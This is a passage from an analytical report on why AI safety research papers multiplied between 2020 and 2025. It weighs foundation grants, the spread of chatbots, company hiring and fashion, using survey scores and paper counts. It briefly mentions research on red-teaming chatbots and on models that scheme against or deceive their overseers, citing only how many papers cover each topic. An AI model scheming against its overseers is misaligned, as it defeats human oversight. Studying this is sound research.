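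The survey by Bo and colleagues gives the most direct evidence about funding, although many of its respondents came through a conference on safe and ethical AI. Respondents rated obstacles to research with human participants from 0 to 4. Lack of funding scored 2.1 among technical researchers and 2.2 among sociotechnical ones, so it doesn't explain why technical researchers do fewer such studies. The two groups differed more on uncertainty about the methods, which scored 1.9 among technical researchers and 0.87 among sociotechnical ones. A funder who wanted technical researchers to study chatbot users might therefore need to offer training or collaborators as well as larger grants.

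### The timing of papers and money

Silva and Oduro counted 160 safety papers in 2023 and 580 in 2024. Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants more than tripled in 2025, so the extra money can't have caused the 2024 increase in papers. It probably had little effect on papers in 2025 either, because researchers need time to do the work and must submit it months before a conference.

Earlier grants could have contributed. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a forum post based on a table of 323 events in the field's history, reports that Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety peaked at $81.7 million in 2021. The FTX Future Fund's grants followed in 2022. A doctoral student who started on one of these grants might have published a first major paper in 2024. But if the delay between grant and paper can be anywhere from one to four years, almost any pattern of grants is consistent with a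 field that grows every year.

The collapse of FTX in late 2022 is a better test because it caused a large loss of funding. The number of safety papers still more than tripled between 2023 and 2024 and then doubled again. Some grantees were still spending earlier grants, so the loss may have affected them later. Even so, such rapid growth suggests that the field had other support, such as university posts and company salaries.

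Coefficient Giving's grants also seem too small to have paid for most of the published safety papers. If a conference paper cost $100,000 in salaries and computing, the $46 million that Coefficient Giving gave to technical safety in 2024 would pay for 460 papers, about a third of the safety papers accepted in 2025. The real share is probably smaller, because many grantees spend money on other things or publish elsewhere.

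Ethics provides the opposite test, because one of its funding programmes ended. NSF and Amazon announced the last winners of their fairness programme in 2022, but ethics kept its share of conference papers until at least 2025. Grants from the final round could last three years, however, so any decline may not have appeared yet.

*A genealogy of AI safety* also compares funding with publications for individual topics. Preprints on interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025, while the post's table contains only about $1 million in grants for the topic. It concludes that attention to interpretability was about 37 times what the grants would predict. The $1 million is almost certainly too low. Open Philanthropy's earlier $16.6 million competition alone supported at least six interpretability projects, and a table of grants leaves out the salaries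 that companies such as Anthropic pay their researchers. The comparison still shows that a topic can grow quickly without many grants labelled for it.

### Chatbots, jobs and fashion

The spread of chatbots after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 fits both the timing of the growth and the change in topics. In 2020, 56% of the safety papers tried to understand how models work. By 2025 this had fallen to 33%, while research on attacking, constraining or testing models had risen from 18% to 60%. Some of this research, such as studying how people trick chatbots, was hard to do before capable chatbots existed.

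The theory of ideal agents fell from 18% of safety papers to 0.6% over the same period, even though the number of papers on it went from about six to about eight. Chatbots seem to have brought a far larger number of other people into the field, more than they drove the theorists away.

Funding and chatbots aren't entirely separate explanations. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, helped make ChatGPT possible. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and others had developed the technique by 2017, partly as safety research. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, preprints on the technique rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as it became a standard part of machine learning. A small amount of early safety research may therefore have helped create the products that later attracted so many researchers. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30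 million in 2017, but there is no evidence that this grant was decisive.

Hiring by AI companies probably strengthened the effect of chatbots. Red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave), alignment training and safeguards make up 43% of the safety papers, and companies that sell chatbots need people who know these subjects. Students who hope to work at these companies have a good reason to publish on them. Neither conference count includes data on where authors worked or later found jobs, so the size of hiring's effect is unknown.

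Ordinary misbehaviour, such as chatbots giving dangerous instructions, could explain much more of the growth in safety papers at conferences than new evidence that models can scheme against their overseers. Red-teaming accounts for 422 of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva and Oduro classified. They classified 14 as mainly about scheming and deception, three as mainly about models deliberately trained to misbehave, and two as mainly about AI control. Some papers related to these three topics may be in other categories, such as oversight, and many researchers publish such work outside conferences.

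Open Philanthropy has long supported research on AI control, but these numbers show little effect on the conference papers so far. Its support may have had more influence on preprints, company research and the careers of people who trained in programmes like MATS.

Safety may also have become fashionable, since authors can attract attention by adding a sentence about it to a paper they would have written anyway. If that were the main cause, safety should increasingly have been a side issue in these papers, but Silva and Oduro found that it became more central as the field grew. However, they read only abstracts, which authors can write with safety in mind whatever their original purpose. They also couldn't tell from their method whether people chose safety topics because they thought they mattered or because they were popular.

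The spread of chatbots is the best single explanation for the growth in conference papers, and demand from AI companies probably contributed. Both could have had this effect without foundations choosing the topics. Grants may still have determined who was ready to do this work when interest surged, and they probably matter more for subjects that companies have little reason to support.

### Linking papers to grants

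Neither conference count records who funded the research. Many authors acknowledge their funders, so researchers could add this information to the existing lists. If 15% of safety papers acknowledged a safety foundation in both 2020 and 2025, foundations would have grown with the field without becoming more important to it. If the share had risen from 5% to 30%, they would be a more plausible cause of the field's growth.

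Acknowledgements alone would still miss people who trained on a fellowship years earlier and company employees who have no grant to mention. They could also exaggerate the effect of grants, as the Norwegian and Swiss data showed.

Comparing applicants who won funding with those who narrowly missed it would be more informative. Coefficient Giving could make this possible for its 2025 call by giving independent researchers the applications, the reviewers' ratings and the decisions.
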